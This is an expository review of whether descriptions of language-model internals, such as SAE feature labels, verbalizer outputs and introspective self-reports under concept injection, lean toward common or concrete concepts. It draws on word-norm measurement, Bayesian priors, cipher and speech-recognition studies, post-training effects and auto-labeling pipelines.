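# Frequency and concreteness bias in feature labels and model self-descriptions

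## What is being described, and how commonness and concreteness are measured

Descriptions of a language model's inner workings have a frequency bias if they tend to name concepts more common than the true ones, and a concreteness bias if they tend to name concepts closer to the senses than the true ones. Either bias would matter in practice because people mostly learn about a model's computations by reading descriptions, which a language model has usually written.

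An experiment in Lederman and Mahowald (2026), *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, shows the problem clearly. They took a concept, such as "algorithms", and recorded the numbers that a model computes when it processes a prompt about it. They then subtracted the numbers for a neutral prompt, which left a list that roughly represents the concept alone. Next, they added a multiple of that list to the model's computation, a procedure called concept injection, while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. One sample reply in their grading instructions says that there is an injected thought and that it is about "apple". They wrote this reply as an example of a wrong answer, so it is not from a logged trial, but "apple" was also the most frequent wrong guess in both of the models they tested.

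The reply is right that the researchers had put something in, but it names a piece of fruit instead of an idea from mathematics and computing. One such swap does not prove a bias, because any wrong guess has to name something. The questions are whether the swaps tend in one direction over hundreds of concepts, and whether other ways of describing a model's internals tend in the same direction.

### Activations, features and labels

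A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, often thousands long, called the activation. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, apparently because the model stores many more patterns than the list has numbers, so each number takes part in many patterns.

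Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning particular mixtures of the numbers. A feature is a direction that responds to some pattern in the input: mentions of a city, say, or legal phrasing, or the end of a quotation. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few parts out of a large dictionary. If x is the activation, the SAE approximates it as

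x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active on this token. Training pushes the SAE to match x closely while keeping nearly every f at zero. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses SAEs on one of Google's Gemma models. The dictionary for each layer has 16,384 features, and only about 10 to 20 of them are active at a time.

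The output is a numbered list of unnamed directions. The Gemma model's 62 layers yield about a million features, too many for people to inspect, so a language model called the explainer labels them. The explainer receives the passages of text on which a feature responds most strongly (its top-activating examples) and writes a short label for whatever they seem to share. Directories such as Neuronpedia publish the labels, and auditors and researchers rely on them to understand a model or change its behavior. The labels are indirect, because the explainer receives only a handful of passages from the top end of a feature's range and never the direction itself.

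Feature labels are one of four kinds of description in common use. Researchers can also decode activations without going through examples, using a verbalizer, a language model trained to turn an activation into a sentence. They can ask the model for a self-report about its own state, as in the "apple" case. They can also read the model's written reasoning, the step-by-step text it produces before a final answer, which readers often take as a record of how it reached that answer. These four methods work in very different ways, so a bias in self-reports may make a bias in labels more plausible, but it does not establish one.

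### Counting how common a word is

Commonness is easier to measure than concreteness, because a computer can count words. The usual source for American English is SUBTLEX-US, a count over 51 million words of film subtitles. Subtitles track spoken language well, as *The linguistic dimensions of concrete and abstract concepts* (Strik Lievers, Bolognesi and Winter, 2021) points out. New and Brysbaert, who compiled the count in 2009, give two figures for every word: its occurrences per million words and the share of films in which it appears. The share of films is a useful check, since a word that one script repeats two hundred times would otherwise look more common than it is.

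Raw counts run from zero into the millions, so researchers often use a logarithm. On the Zipf scale, a word's value is the base-10 logarithm of its count per billion words, so a word one point higher is ten times as common. The University of Nottingham, which hosts a British counterpart of the corpus, treats values from 1 to 3 as low frequency and from 4 to 7 as high. Lederman and Mahowald report that "apple" makes up 0.003% of the words in SUBTLEX. That is about 30 per million, or 4.5 on the Zipf scale, which makes it a common word but far from the most common. "Human" is about four times as common. AHabit of naming the most frequent word available therefore cannot explain why a model favors "apple".

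Subtitle counts may also exaggerate how rare technical concepts are for a language model. The relevant measure should be how often a concept appeared in the model's training text, which outsiders can seldom count. Training text contains a lot of code and reference prose, which film scripts mostly lack, so "algorithm" is probably much rarer in subtitles than in training text.

### Rating how concrete a word is

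Measuring concreteness requires human ratings. The standard ones come from *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014), in which more than four thousand people recruited online scored words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The instructions define a concrete word as one for something a person can experience directly, through the senses or by doing it. Such a word is easiest to explain by pointing or demonstrating, for example by pointing to a couch or jumping up and down. An abstract word depends on language for its meaning and has to be explained with other words. Most words received about 25 ratings, and the final list keeps the 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions that at least 85% of the raters knew.

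"Carrot" has the top concreteness score of 5.0, and "hope" has 1.19. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025), which uses the same ratings, cites "bicycle" at 4.89 and "justice" at 1.45. "Sailing" (4.17), "atom" (3.34) and "myth" (2.17) fall in between.

How concrete a word is often doesn't match how common it is, though people tend to conflate the two. Hugging Face's *concreteness ratings*, a public copy of the data that includes the subtitle counts, lists "sled" at 5.00 and "human" at 4.93, so they are about equally concrete. But "human" occurs 6,363 times in the subtitles and "sled" 149 times. "Cymbal", at 4.92, occurs 13 times. "Hope" is an everyday word near the abstract end of the scale. Brysbaert and colleagues note a group of objects, including thimbles and nectarines, that people know well from daily life but hardly ever talk about. A model that answered "thimble" whenever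 it was uncertain would have a strong concreteness bias but no frequency bias.

In principle, a researcher can use these norms to measure bias by taking the difference between the ratings of the true word and the word the model named, then averaging over many trials. Lederman and Mahowald did this with a pool of 821 injected concepts whose mean concreteness was 3.76. Someone who drew words at random from that pool would usually pick a word more concrete than "peace" and less concrete than "bread", even with no bias. A handful of abstract concepts with concrete wrong answers is therefore weak evidence, and the shift has to remain after averaging over the whole range of concreteness.

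### Where the norms fall short

The ratings are for words, and a word can have several meanings. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (2023), which reanalyzes the data, notes that the raters saw each word without context or part of speech. Some ratings are strange as a result. "Can" has a rating of 4.55, presumably because people thought of the tin, although in running text it is nearly always the auxiliary verb. "Patient" has a rating of 2.50, which fits the adjective better than the noun. Looking up the words in a label like "patient records" therefore gives a rating that fits the wrong meaning of "patient".

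Brysbaert and colleagues asked people to consider all the senses when rating concreteness, but the ratings follow sight and touch. "Deafening" got 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, although both describe things that anyone with hearing has experienced. "Loving" got 1.73, far below "sailing", even though many more people have loved than sailed. A shift toward higher ratings is therefore a shift toward what people can see and touch.

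The list leaves out proper names, so a label that names a person or a city has no score. It also leaves out words that too many raters did not know, which removed about a third of the candidates, many of them names of obscure animals and plants. These words are rare but concrete, so they would help a researcher tell a frequency bias from a concreteness bias.

The bigger difficulty with labels is that they are phrases. To get around this, Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the concreteness of 62,889 expressions that people had already rated. Its scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.8, which is close to the best result possible because the human averages have an estimated reliability of only 0.84. The correlation fell to 0.56 on 486 common idioms, partly because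 nearly all idioms score low, so their scores vary little. For instance, people gave "a golden key can open any door" a 1, and the model gave it a 2. The model's scores also tended to be more extreme than people's, so Martínez and colleagues suggest using its rankings instead of its raw scores.

The method could plausibly be applied to feature labels, with some caution. It was used on stock expressions such as "bird watcher", which differ from a label like "hedged statements in scientific abstracts". A language model would also be grading text that another language model wrote, and both might miss the same things.

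Scoring words doesn't help when a feature matches no word or phrase. A direction might respond to the second item in any list, or to a mixture of tone and topic that English has no name for. Any label written for it will have a concreteness score, but there is no correct word whose score could be subtracted from the label's score. Token distribution entropy avoids words by measuring how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, but it is only a rough proxy for abstractness.

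### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A complaint that descriptions "miss the abstract content" could mean several things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

It could mean that the describer names things that are too common or too concrete, which is bias in the sense defined above. For example, a describer that fails on a fifth of abstract concepts and a fifth of concrete ones is still biased if it answers "dog" every time it fails. To detect this bias, a researcher needs the wrong answers and independent knowledge of the right ones. Concept injection provides both, which is why the direct evidence comes mainly from injection experiments. Nobody knows the right answer for an SAE feature, so researchers can only look at more examples.

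The complaint could also be that the describer makes more mistakes on rare or abstract content than elsewhere. Suppose it always recognizes "bicycle" but mistakes "justice" for "equality" half the time. The concreteness rating of "equality" is 1.41 and that of "justice" is 1.45, so the wrong answers are no more concrete than the right one. Uneven error of this kind can still be mistaken for bias. If a describer fails only on abstract concepts and then picks a word at random from a mixed pool, its wrong answers will be more concrete than the correct ones on average, because the correct ones are near the bottom of the scale. The remedy is to compare its wrong answers with random draws for the same failed trials, not with the middle of the scale.

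A label can name the right concept but misstate how much the feature covers. Karne gives the hypothetical case of a feature labeled "deception" that responds mainly to deception in English, less in Russian, and even less in Serbian written in Cyrillic. A rarer or more abstract word would not improve this label. It needs to state the feature's range, because an auditor who trusted it could overlook the same content in another script. A label can also be too narrow, such as "jazz" for a feature that responds to all kinds of music. This is not in itself evidence of concreteness bias. Narrower words often sound more vivid, but they are not necessarily more concrete, since algebra, for example, is narrower than mathematics but no easier to see or touch.

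## Why weak evidence leads to a common answer

A describer with only weak evidence can still give a definite answer, and that answer will usually be a common one. This follows from ordinary probability, and a person in the same position would do the same. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a description is right, given the evidence, is proportional to two factors multiplied together:

P(description | evidence) ∝ P(description) × P(evidence | description)

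P(description) is the prior, or how likely the description was before any evidence. P(evidence | description) is the likelihood, or how well the evidence fits that description.

Suppose a describer has to choose between "apple" and "irony". In this invented example, its prior is 0.30 for "apple" and 0.003 for "irony", and the evidence favors "irony" by 20 to 1. Multiplying gives 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 for "apple" and 0.003 × 20 = 0.06 for "irony", so "apple" is still five times as likely. The evidence would have to favor "irony" by 100 to 1 to make the two equally likely, and by 900 to 1 to make "irony" nine times as likely as "apple". A concept with a prior of 0.03 would need only 10 to 1 to match "apple", so evidence of 20 to 1 would make it the likelier answer.

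How the describer chooses its answer also matters. If it always gives the most likely answer, it says "apple" every time. If it picks between the two words in proportion to their probabilities, it says "irony" about once in six tries.

This reasoning is sound if the prior is accurate. When "apple" is the right answer a hundred times as often as "irony", a describer that reasons this way makes as few errors as possible, though most of its errors fall on rare concepts. In injection experiments, however, the researchers choose the concepts. Lederman and Mahowald tested each of their 821 concepts equally often, so the accurate prior was 1/821 for each. With that prior, the same 20 to 1 evidence makes "irony" twenty times as likely as "apple". A model that still answers "apple" is using a prior that fits ordinary text but not the experiment.

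### Evidence from ciphers and speech recognition

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested for this pull toward probable answers in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so each message has only one correct decoding. They took ordinary news sentences, swapped in unlikely words to make a less probable set ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words to make a third, even less probable set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

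McCoy and colleagues argue that a model understands the cipher imperfectly, so several answers have a nonzero likelihood and the prior helps determine which one the model gives. If the model understood the cipher perfectly, every wrong answer would have a likelihood of zero and the prior would make no difference. They claim only that the model's behavior should resemble that of a system that computes a prior and a likelihood, not that the model literally computes them.

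The models' mistakes support this account more strongly than their accuracy does, since improbable sentences could be harder for other reasons. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) changed one word in a likely sentence so that, in the correct answer, people's names were "chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". On messages of this kind, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary version more often than the correct one. On a rarely used cipher that it could hardly decode, GPT-4 turned a sentence about a university professor into "To be or not to be". The first error replaces one word with a more familiar one, while the second replaces the whole message. A describer of activations could make either kind of error, but only the second is a default guess, the answer it gives when it has little or no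 evidence.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the cipher test on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable, and the model tended to produce more reasoning text before it reached an improbable answer. All of these systems are old now, and their scores don't show how well a current model decodes ciphers. But the argument about priors applies to any task where a model is unsure, and naming the content of an activation is harder and less familiar than decoding a shift cipher.

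A speech recognition model can output a common phrase even when it has no evidence of speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's transcription model Whisper 301,317 recordings that contained no speech. Whisper produced words for 40% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.76% of these invented transcripts, and "thanks for watching" made up 10.32%. When the researchers cut the same recordings to different lengths, the invented text usually changed, so the sound alone did not determine it.

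### Frequent words or typical ones

Whisper's defaults are common phrases, but word frequency doesn't explain them well. "The" is far more frequent in English than "thanks for watching", yet it made up only 2.5% of the invented transcripts. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community", which hardly anyone has ever said aloud, made up 0.46%. Barański and colleagues point to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Stretches without speech often come near the end of a video, where such phrases also appear, which may be why Whisper produces them.

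A similar gap between word frequency and default answers appears in language models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in categories such as gemstones, reptiles and virtues. On average, the most popular answer in a category made up 63% of the answers. If the models had drawn from the same set of answers in proportion to how common each word is, it would have made up only 12%. More common words did tend to get more answers within a category, with a modest average correlation of 0.30. But the size of the top answer's lead barely correlated with how common the word was (0.08). Frequency seems to influence which words come up at all, while something else determines which one is most popular.

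The obvious candidate explanation is prototypicality, or how well an item represents its category. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. The census fits this idea because its answers varied most in categories that seem to have no single best example, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23% of answers. But this reasoning may be circular, because a wide spread of answers would also make someone think a category has no best example. Typicality has to be measured separately, by asking people, and models may judge it differently. The same paper found that models were worse at picking the more typical item in categories for which people could name more examples.

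Frequency predicts answers better when the question gives no category for an answer to be typical of. In *phonemic fluency* tests, people name words that begin with a given letter. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) gave this task to language models and found that a word's frequency and the age at which people learn it were among the most reliable predictors of how often a model produced it. Even together, the word properties it tested explained only about 36% of the variation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

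These results are easier to reconcile if the prior is a word's probability as an answer to the question asked, which can be very different from its share of all text. A request for a fruit makes "apple" likely and "the" nearly impossible. Prototypicality then seems to explain a default better when the question suggests a category, and frequency matters more when it doesn't. An injected thought could be about anything, so it isn't clear whether a model treats a question about it as suggesting a category. Small changes in wording may also matter, as Lederman and Mahowald found when they asked one of their models to name a word. To learn a describer's default, a researcher has to ask the same model the same question without giving it any content to describe, rather than rely on subtitle counts.

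### What post-training may add

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then post-train it to behave as an assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. Post-training could strengthen the model's default answers.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the effect to human raters, who seem to like text that sounds familiar. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, where both answers in a pair addressed the same question and had the same correctness score. The answer to which a base model (one without post-training) assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They model the reward for an answer as its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, so a positive α means that, of two equally useful answers, the more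 typical one gets a higher reward. They estimated α as 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what this bonus does to a trained model. If two answers are equally useful, the model's odds between them become the base model's odds raised to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

where β is how strongly training penalizes the model for departing from the base model. Take γ = 2 as a round number and go back to "apple" and "irony". The evidence had left "apple" ahead by 5 to 1, and squaring makes that 25 to 1. A model that samples its answers would now say "irony" once in 26 tries instead of once in six. But suppose the evidence had favored "irony" by 200 to 1, which puts "irony" ahead by 2 to 1. Squaring makes that 4 to 1. In this formula, typicality bias widens whatever lead there is, and the evidence needed to draw level stays at 100 to 1.

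Rewarding common words as such would make the problem worse, because a rarer answer would need more evidence to overcome the reward. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found signs of such a reward in ten open reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters during training. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each network score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. The networks overvalued frequent tokens. An extra reward of δ multiplies an answer's odds by e raised to the power δ/β. If "apple" got an extra 0.3 and β were 0.1, its odds would rise about twentyfold, and "irony" would need evidence of about 2,000 to 1 to become as likely as "apple". But these rewards don't necessarily favor concrete words. The smallest network's top answers included "LOVE", "felicity" and "HOPE", which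 suit the question and are all abstract.

Preference training may not be the main cause of repetitive answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the preference stage removed another 4%. In the version trained for general instructions, the figures were 38% and 23%. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the example answers, which in the reasoning version came from only two other models. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers that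 the trained model had stopped giving.

Other work from 2026 gives different causes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which would narrow a model's answers even if the raters did not prefer familiar ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can make answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Recent models still give highly uniform answers on at least some tasks. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 chose nearly the same word every time when describing a probability in words. That may simply be consistency, since some words fit a given probability better than others.

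Post-training might also make a model respond less to evidence, which is a different problem from having a strong default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to take one side on everyday questions of value, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. That side soon became the default, as intended. With more training, the models also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, and usually could no longer recognize which answer belonged to it. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly in place. An instruction in a prompt is much clearer evidence than an injected vector, so the result applies only loosely to describers. Still, it suggests that developers could make a describer more responsive to content without first removing its default.

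The default answer may also hide knowledge that a model still has. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a remedy in which the user asks for several answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a plain request. A describer that answered "apple" might list "irony" second if asked for five candidates.

### What a default does to an average

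Default guesses can create the appearance of a bias against abstract content even in a describer that treats all content alike. A simple model shows how. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that the describer either names the true concept or falls back on a default. Let λ be the share of trials in which it names the true concept. Then

average concreteness named = λ × that of the true concepts + (1 − λ) × that of the default guesses

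Subtracting the concreteness of the true concepts from both sides gives the shift:

shift = (1 − λ) × (concreteness of the defaults − concreteness of the true concepts)

If a describer ignores content (λ = 0) and its default answers average 4.5 on the five-point concreteness scale, its answers would be too concrete by 0.74 over Lederman and Mahowald's pool of concepts, which averages 3.76. They would be too concrete by 2.5 on abstract concepts averaging 2.0, and too abstract by 0.4 on very concrete ones averaging 4.9. These differences come only from the concreteness of the concepts, so the smaller error on concrete concepts would not show that the describer handles them better than abstract ones.

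Separating the abstract concepts from the concrete ones doesn't always show whether a describer has special trouble with abstraction. Suppose half the concepts average 2.0 for concreteness, the other half average 4.5, and the defaults again average 4.5. One describer names half of each group correctly. Another names half of the abstract concepts and all of the concrete ones, so it does have special trouble with abstraction. Both show a shift of 1.25 on the abstract half and none on the concrete half, so only the rate of correct answers in each group distinguishes them.

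The same caution applies to studies that score only the wrong answers, as Lederman and Mahowald's comparison does. Leaving out the correct answers sets λ to 0, so in this simple model the shift measures only the distance between the defaults and the concepts the describer missed. Such a shift is still a concreteness bias, but it doesn't show that abstract concepts are harder to name.

Frequency works the same way. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), a study of word association, found that the rarer the cue word, the more common the response was relative to it, both in people and in three language models. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, since almost any response to a very rare word will be more common than the word itself. The simple model also leaves out an effect of Bayes' rule. A concept with a low prior needs stronger evidence, so λ should be lower for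 rare concepts than for common ones. The same is true of abstract concepts only if the describer also gives them lower priors.

A default answer can also be abstract. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection study on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most common answers were "programming" and "truth". When the researchers injected cats or bread, the model mostly gave one of those two answers, so it mistook concrete concepts for abstract ones. Its default also made it look more successful than it was. It answered "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where that was the injected concept, but also in 43% of the trials with other concepts, so the answer was only about 2.3 times as common when it was correct. It answered "love" in only 38.9% of the trials where that was the injected concept, but that answer was 8.1 times as common when it was correct. An answer of "love" is therefore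 better evidence of what the researchers injected than an answer of "programming".

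## How feature labels are written, and what happens to abstract features

An explainer labels a feature from passages of text, so it seldom has to fall back on a default guess. Its labels could still be biased toward common or concrete concepts, because the way someone chooses the passages, marks them up or words the request can hide an abstract pattern.

### From a body of text to a label

Automatic labeling began with neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain neurons in the much older GPT-2, using passages that activated them. The same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to SAE features and also showed the explainer some passages from lower in a feature's range. Most later pipelines follow similar steps. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in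 Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version called Delphi, which works like this:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large body of text, here 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active.
3. Highlight the active tokens and list their strengths after the passage.
4. Ask the explainer, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, for a short description of the pattern.
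5. Store the answer as the feature's label.

Labeling a million features this way would cost about $200, by their estimate.

Neuronpedia, the public directory of labels, has more than one version of the request sent to the explainer. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two. One lists the tokens of the five top-activating examples, with each token's activation strength next to it, and asks the explainer to finish a sentence that starts "the main thing this neuron does is find". The other shows the top 20 examples as ordinary text, with delimiters around the active tokens, and asks what they have in common.

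Some of these details could make abstract features harder to label. Thirty-two tokens is only about two dozen English words, so if a feature tracks whether a writer is taking back a point from two paragraphs earlier, the excerpt will include the active words but not the point. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on long contexts, and they leave those features for future work. Highlighting also draws attention to single words, and Neuronpedia's unfinished sentence is worded as if the feature detects one main thing.

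Explainers can still write good abstract labels. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs with about a million features per layer on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. One feature is active only on the "<=" sign in a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. GPT-5.5 labeled it "Binary search loop condition", which describes the sign's role in the program rather than the sign itself. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the much weaker GPT-4o-mini labeled one feature "Critical Reception of Media" and another "Reference to Number 21". These are selected examples, so they show that abstract labels are possible but not how often explainers get them right.

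### Why the strongest examples look alike

Zhuo and colleagues noticed while building their pipeline that top-activating examples are often very similar to one another, which "biases the explainer toward the literal surface pattern" they share. They give this as their reason for changing their method, but don't say how many labels the bias affected.

The similarity probably comes from the way an SAE computes a feature's strength. The SAE multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and sets the total to zero if it is too low. A passage can therefore score well by matching the main pattern, and score even higher if its topic, wording and grammar also raise the total. The highest-scoring passages tend to combine all of these.

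An invented feature shows what this does to a label. Suppose the feature responds when someone reverses an earlier decision, and a search of the corpus finds these passages:

| Strength | Passage, with the active words in italics |
|---|---|
| 9.8 | The appeals court *overturned* his conviction. |
| 9.7 | The high court *overturned* the ruling by five votes to four. |
| 9.5 | Judges *overturned* the ban on Friday. |
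| 6.1 | The council *scrapped* the bypass it had approved in May. |
| 3.9 | She had said yes, but by morning she had *changed her mind*. |
| 0.8 | He put the coat *back* on its hook. |

An explainer given only the top three passages will probably produce the label "courts overturning rulings". That label fits all three passages but leaves out the council and the woman who changed her mind. It is also more concrete than "reversing an earlier decision", because it names courts, which are places people can visit.

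Top-activating examples are not a random sample of the passages that activate a feature, and an explainer that assumes they are can reason soundly to a label that is too narrow. Suppose courts appear in a tenth of all passages about reversed decisions, and the explainer gets five examples, all about courts. If the examples were a random sample, a feature for reversals in general would produce such a set once in 100,000 draws (0.1⁵), while a feature for court reversals would produce one every time. By Bayes' rule, this would multiply the odds in favor of the narrow label by 100,000, enough to overcome almost any prior. But if passages about courts activate either feature most strongly, the top examples would all be about courts in both cases, so they are no evidence for one label over the other.

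### Sampling more widely

The obvious remedy is to include weaker examples. In the invented case, one passage about the council rules out the court label, and five random passages would almost certainly include at least one without a court. But weak activations may be noise. An explainer that treats the coat passage as meaningful might write "returning to an earlier state", which fits all six passages but also fits tides and migrating birds.

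Paulo and colleagues found both problems in real features. Labels written from only the top examples were often concise and specific but missed much of what activated the feature. When they sampled evenly from ten bands of activation strength, some labels became too broad to mean much. Random sampling from a wider set of examples covered more kinds of passage but sometimes covered the strongest ones less well. None of these settings is right for every feature, because a labeler can't tell from the examples alone whether a weak response is part of the pattern or an accident.

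Zhuo and colleagues give their explainer the five strongest passages and five random ones from the rest of the feature's range. They tell it in the prompt that the random passages are there to prevent overfitting to extreme cases. They also give it the ten tokens that the feature makes most likely in the model's output and the ten it makes least likely. They don't compare the resulting labels with labels from top examples alone, so the gain is unknown. *DLM-Scope* (2026) also collects passages from below the top of the range, along with random ones, but its explainer still writes labels from high-activation examples.

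The same prompt allows the explainer to answer "Uninterpretable" when the evidence shows no consistent pattern. This should reduce default guesses, but it could also skew the collection of labels. Passages that share an abstract pattern may have no word in common, so the explainer may answer "Uninterpretable" more often for abstract features. The remaining labels would then overrepresent concrete features, even if every label were correct. To check for this, a researcher would need to compare how often the explainer gives that answer for abstract and concrete features.

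Other instructions in the prompt could affect how abstract the labels are. One is to replace vague labels with "concrete" ones, which in the prompt's examples means specific ones, such as "European capitals" instead of "locations". That is good advice unless the feature responds to locations in general. The explainer is also told that early layers tend to hold surface features, middle layers abstract ones, and late layers features that shape the output. It is supposed to use this only to break ties, but this still makes the labels weak evidence on whether middle layers are more abstract.

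### The coffee feature that responds to coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Neuronpedia's feature labels for a small Llama model by trying the features on new text. One feature, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". They then suppressed the feature while the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model wrote "coffin", but with the feature suppressed it used other words, such as "casket".

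The examples given to the explainer may not have included the word "coffin". Suppose the feature responds equally to "coffee" and "coffin", and "coffee" appears ten times as often in the corpus. The chance that none of five top examples contains "coffin" is then (10/11)⁵, or about 62%. With 20 examples, it drops to about 15%. Frequency bias can therefore come from the corpus, even if the explainer doesn't favor common words. Ronge and colleagues don't establish whether this happened.

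The coffee label also complicates the worry about surface patterns, because the feature responded to spelling and the explainer described a meaning. This mistake would look like a shift toward the concrete on the word ratings, since people can see and taste coffee, but the explainer did not overlook any deeper idea.

Other labels in the same study were wrong in different ways:

- "References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was too narrow, because the feature also responded to "exposure" in photography.
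- "Words related to coffee" was too broad. Among the coffee terms that Ronge and colleagues tried, the feature responded only to "frappuccino" and "arabica".
- "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was both. The feature responded after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but it did not respond to "coffee" alone.

The drinks label is the clearest example of the error this report is about. The explainer's label names two familiar drinks, but the feature seems to respond to a pattern of phrasing.

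Ronge and colleagues also found abstract labels that matched what the features did. A feature labeled as expressions of regret, mourning and sadness responded to "grief" and "sorrow", and amplifying it made the model's writing gloomy. A feature labeled as "would have" and similar hypothetical phrases was active where the label predicted and, when amplified, filled answers with hypotheticals. They chose all of these cases as illustrations, so the proportion of good and bad labels can't be used to estimate the error rate. They also point out that a mismatch may come from the feature instead of the label, since one feature can mix several human concepts.

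One proposal for such mixtures is PRISM (Kopf et al., 2025), which gives a feature several descriptions. Coffee and coffins could then each get a description, instead of one label that names only the more common of the two or is vague enough to cover both. This only works if the examples include both.

### Labels based on what a feature does

Even a perfect set of examples shows only what activates a feature, not how the feature changes the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature represents something like war as a metaphor for competition, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer given only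 the business passages would miss the metaphor.

They tried two ways of giving the explainer evidence about output. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token:

w = W × LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, W is the matrix, LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step and w is the list of scores. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method, token change, amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

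Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested the labels in two ways. In the input test, another model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text written by the model being studied, one with the feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Labels from top examples usually did better on inputs. For neurons in one Llama model, 85.6% of these labels passed, compared with 71.2% of the labels from vocabulary projection. The order reversed on outputs. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall, and for Gemma-2 features it beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

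In a manual comparison of labels for 100 features, the label from top examples and the one from vocabulary projection were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output tokens pointed to a more general concept than the examples did. In another 23%, the two labels described different aspects of the feature that fit together, and in 13% they seemed unrelated.

The 23% with a more general concept is the best numerical hint so far that top examples lead to labels that are too specific, but it has three weaknesses. The scheme has no category for the opposite case, in which the examples suggest the more general concept, so it can't show which error is more common. An explainer given only a list of words lacks the details that would support a specific label, so it may write a general one regardless of the feature. General labels aren't always abstract, since the example given of a more general label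 is about birdwatching, which is easy to picture.

A feature that affects output may have no simple description in terms of input. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it follow no simple pattern. For this feature, a label based on output is simpler and more abstract than one based on input.

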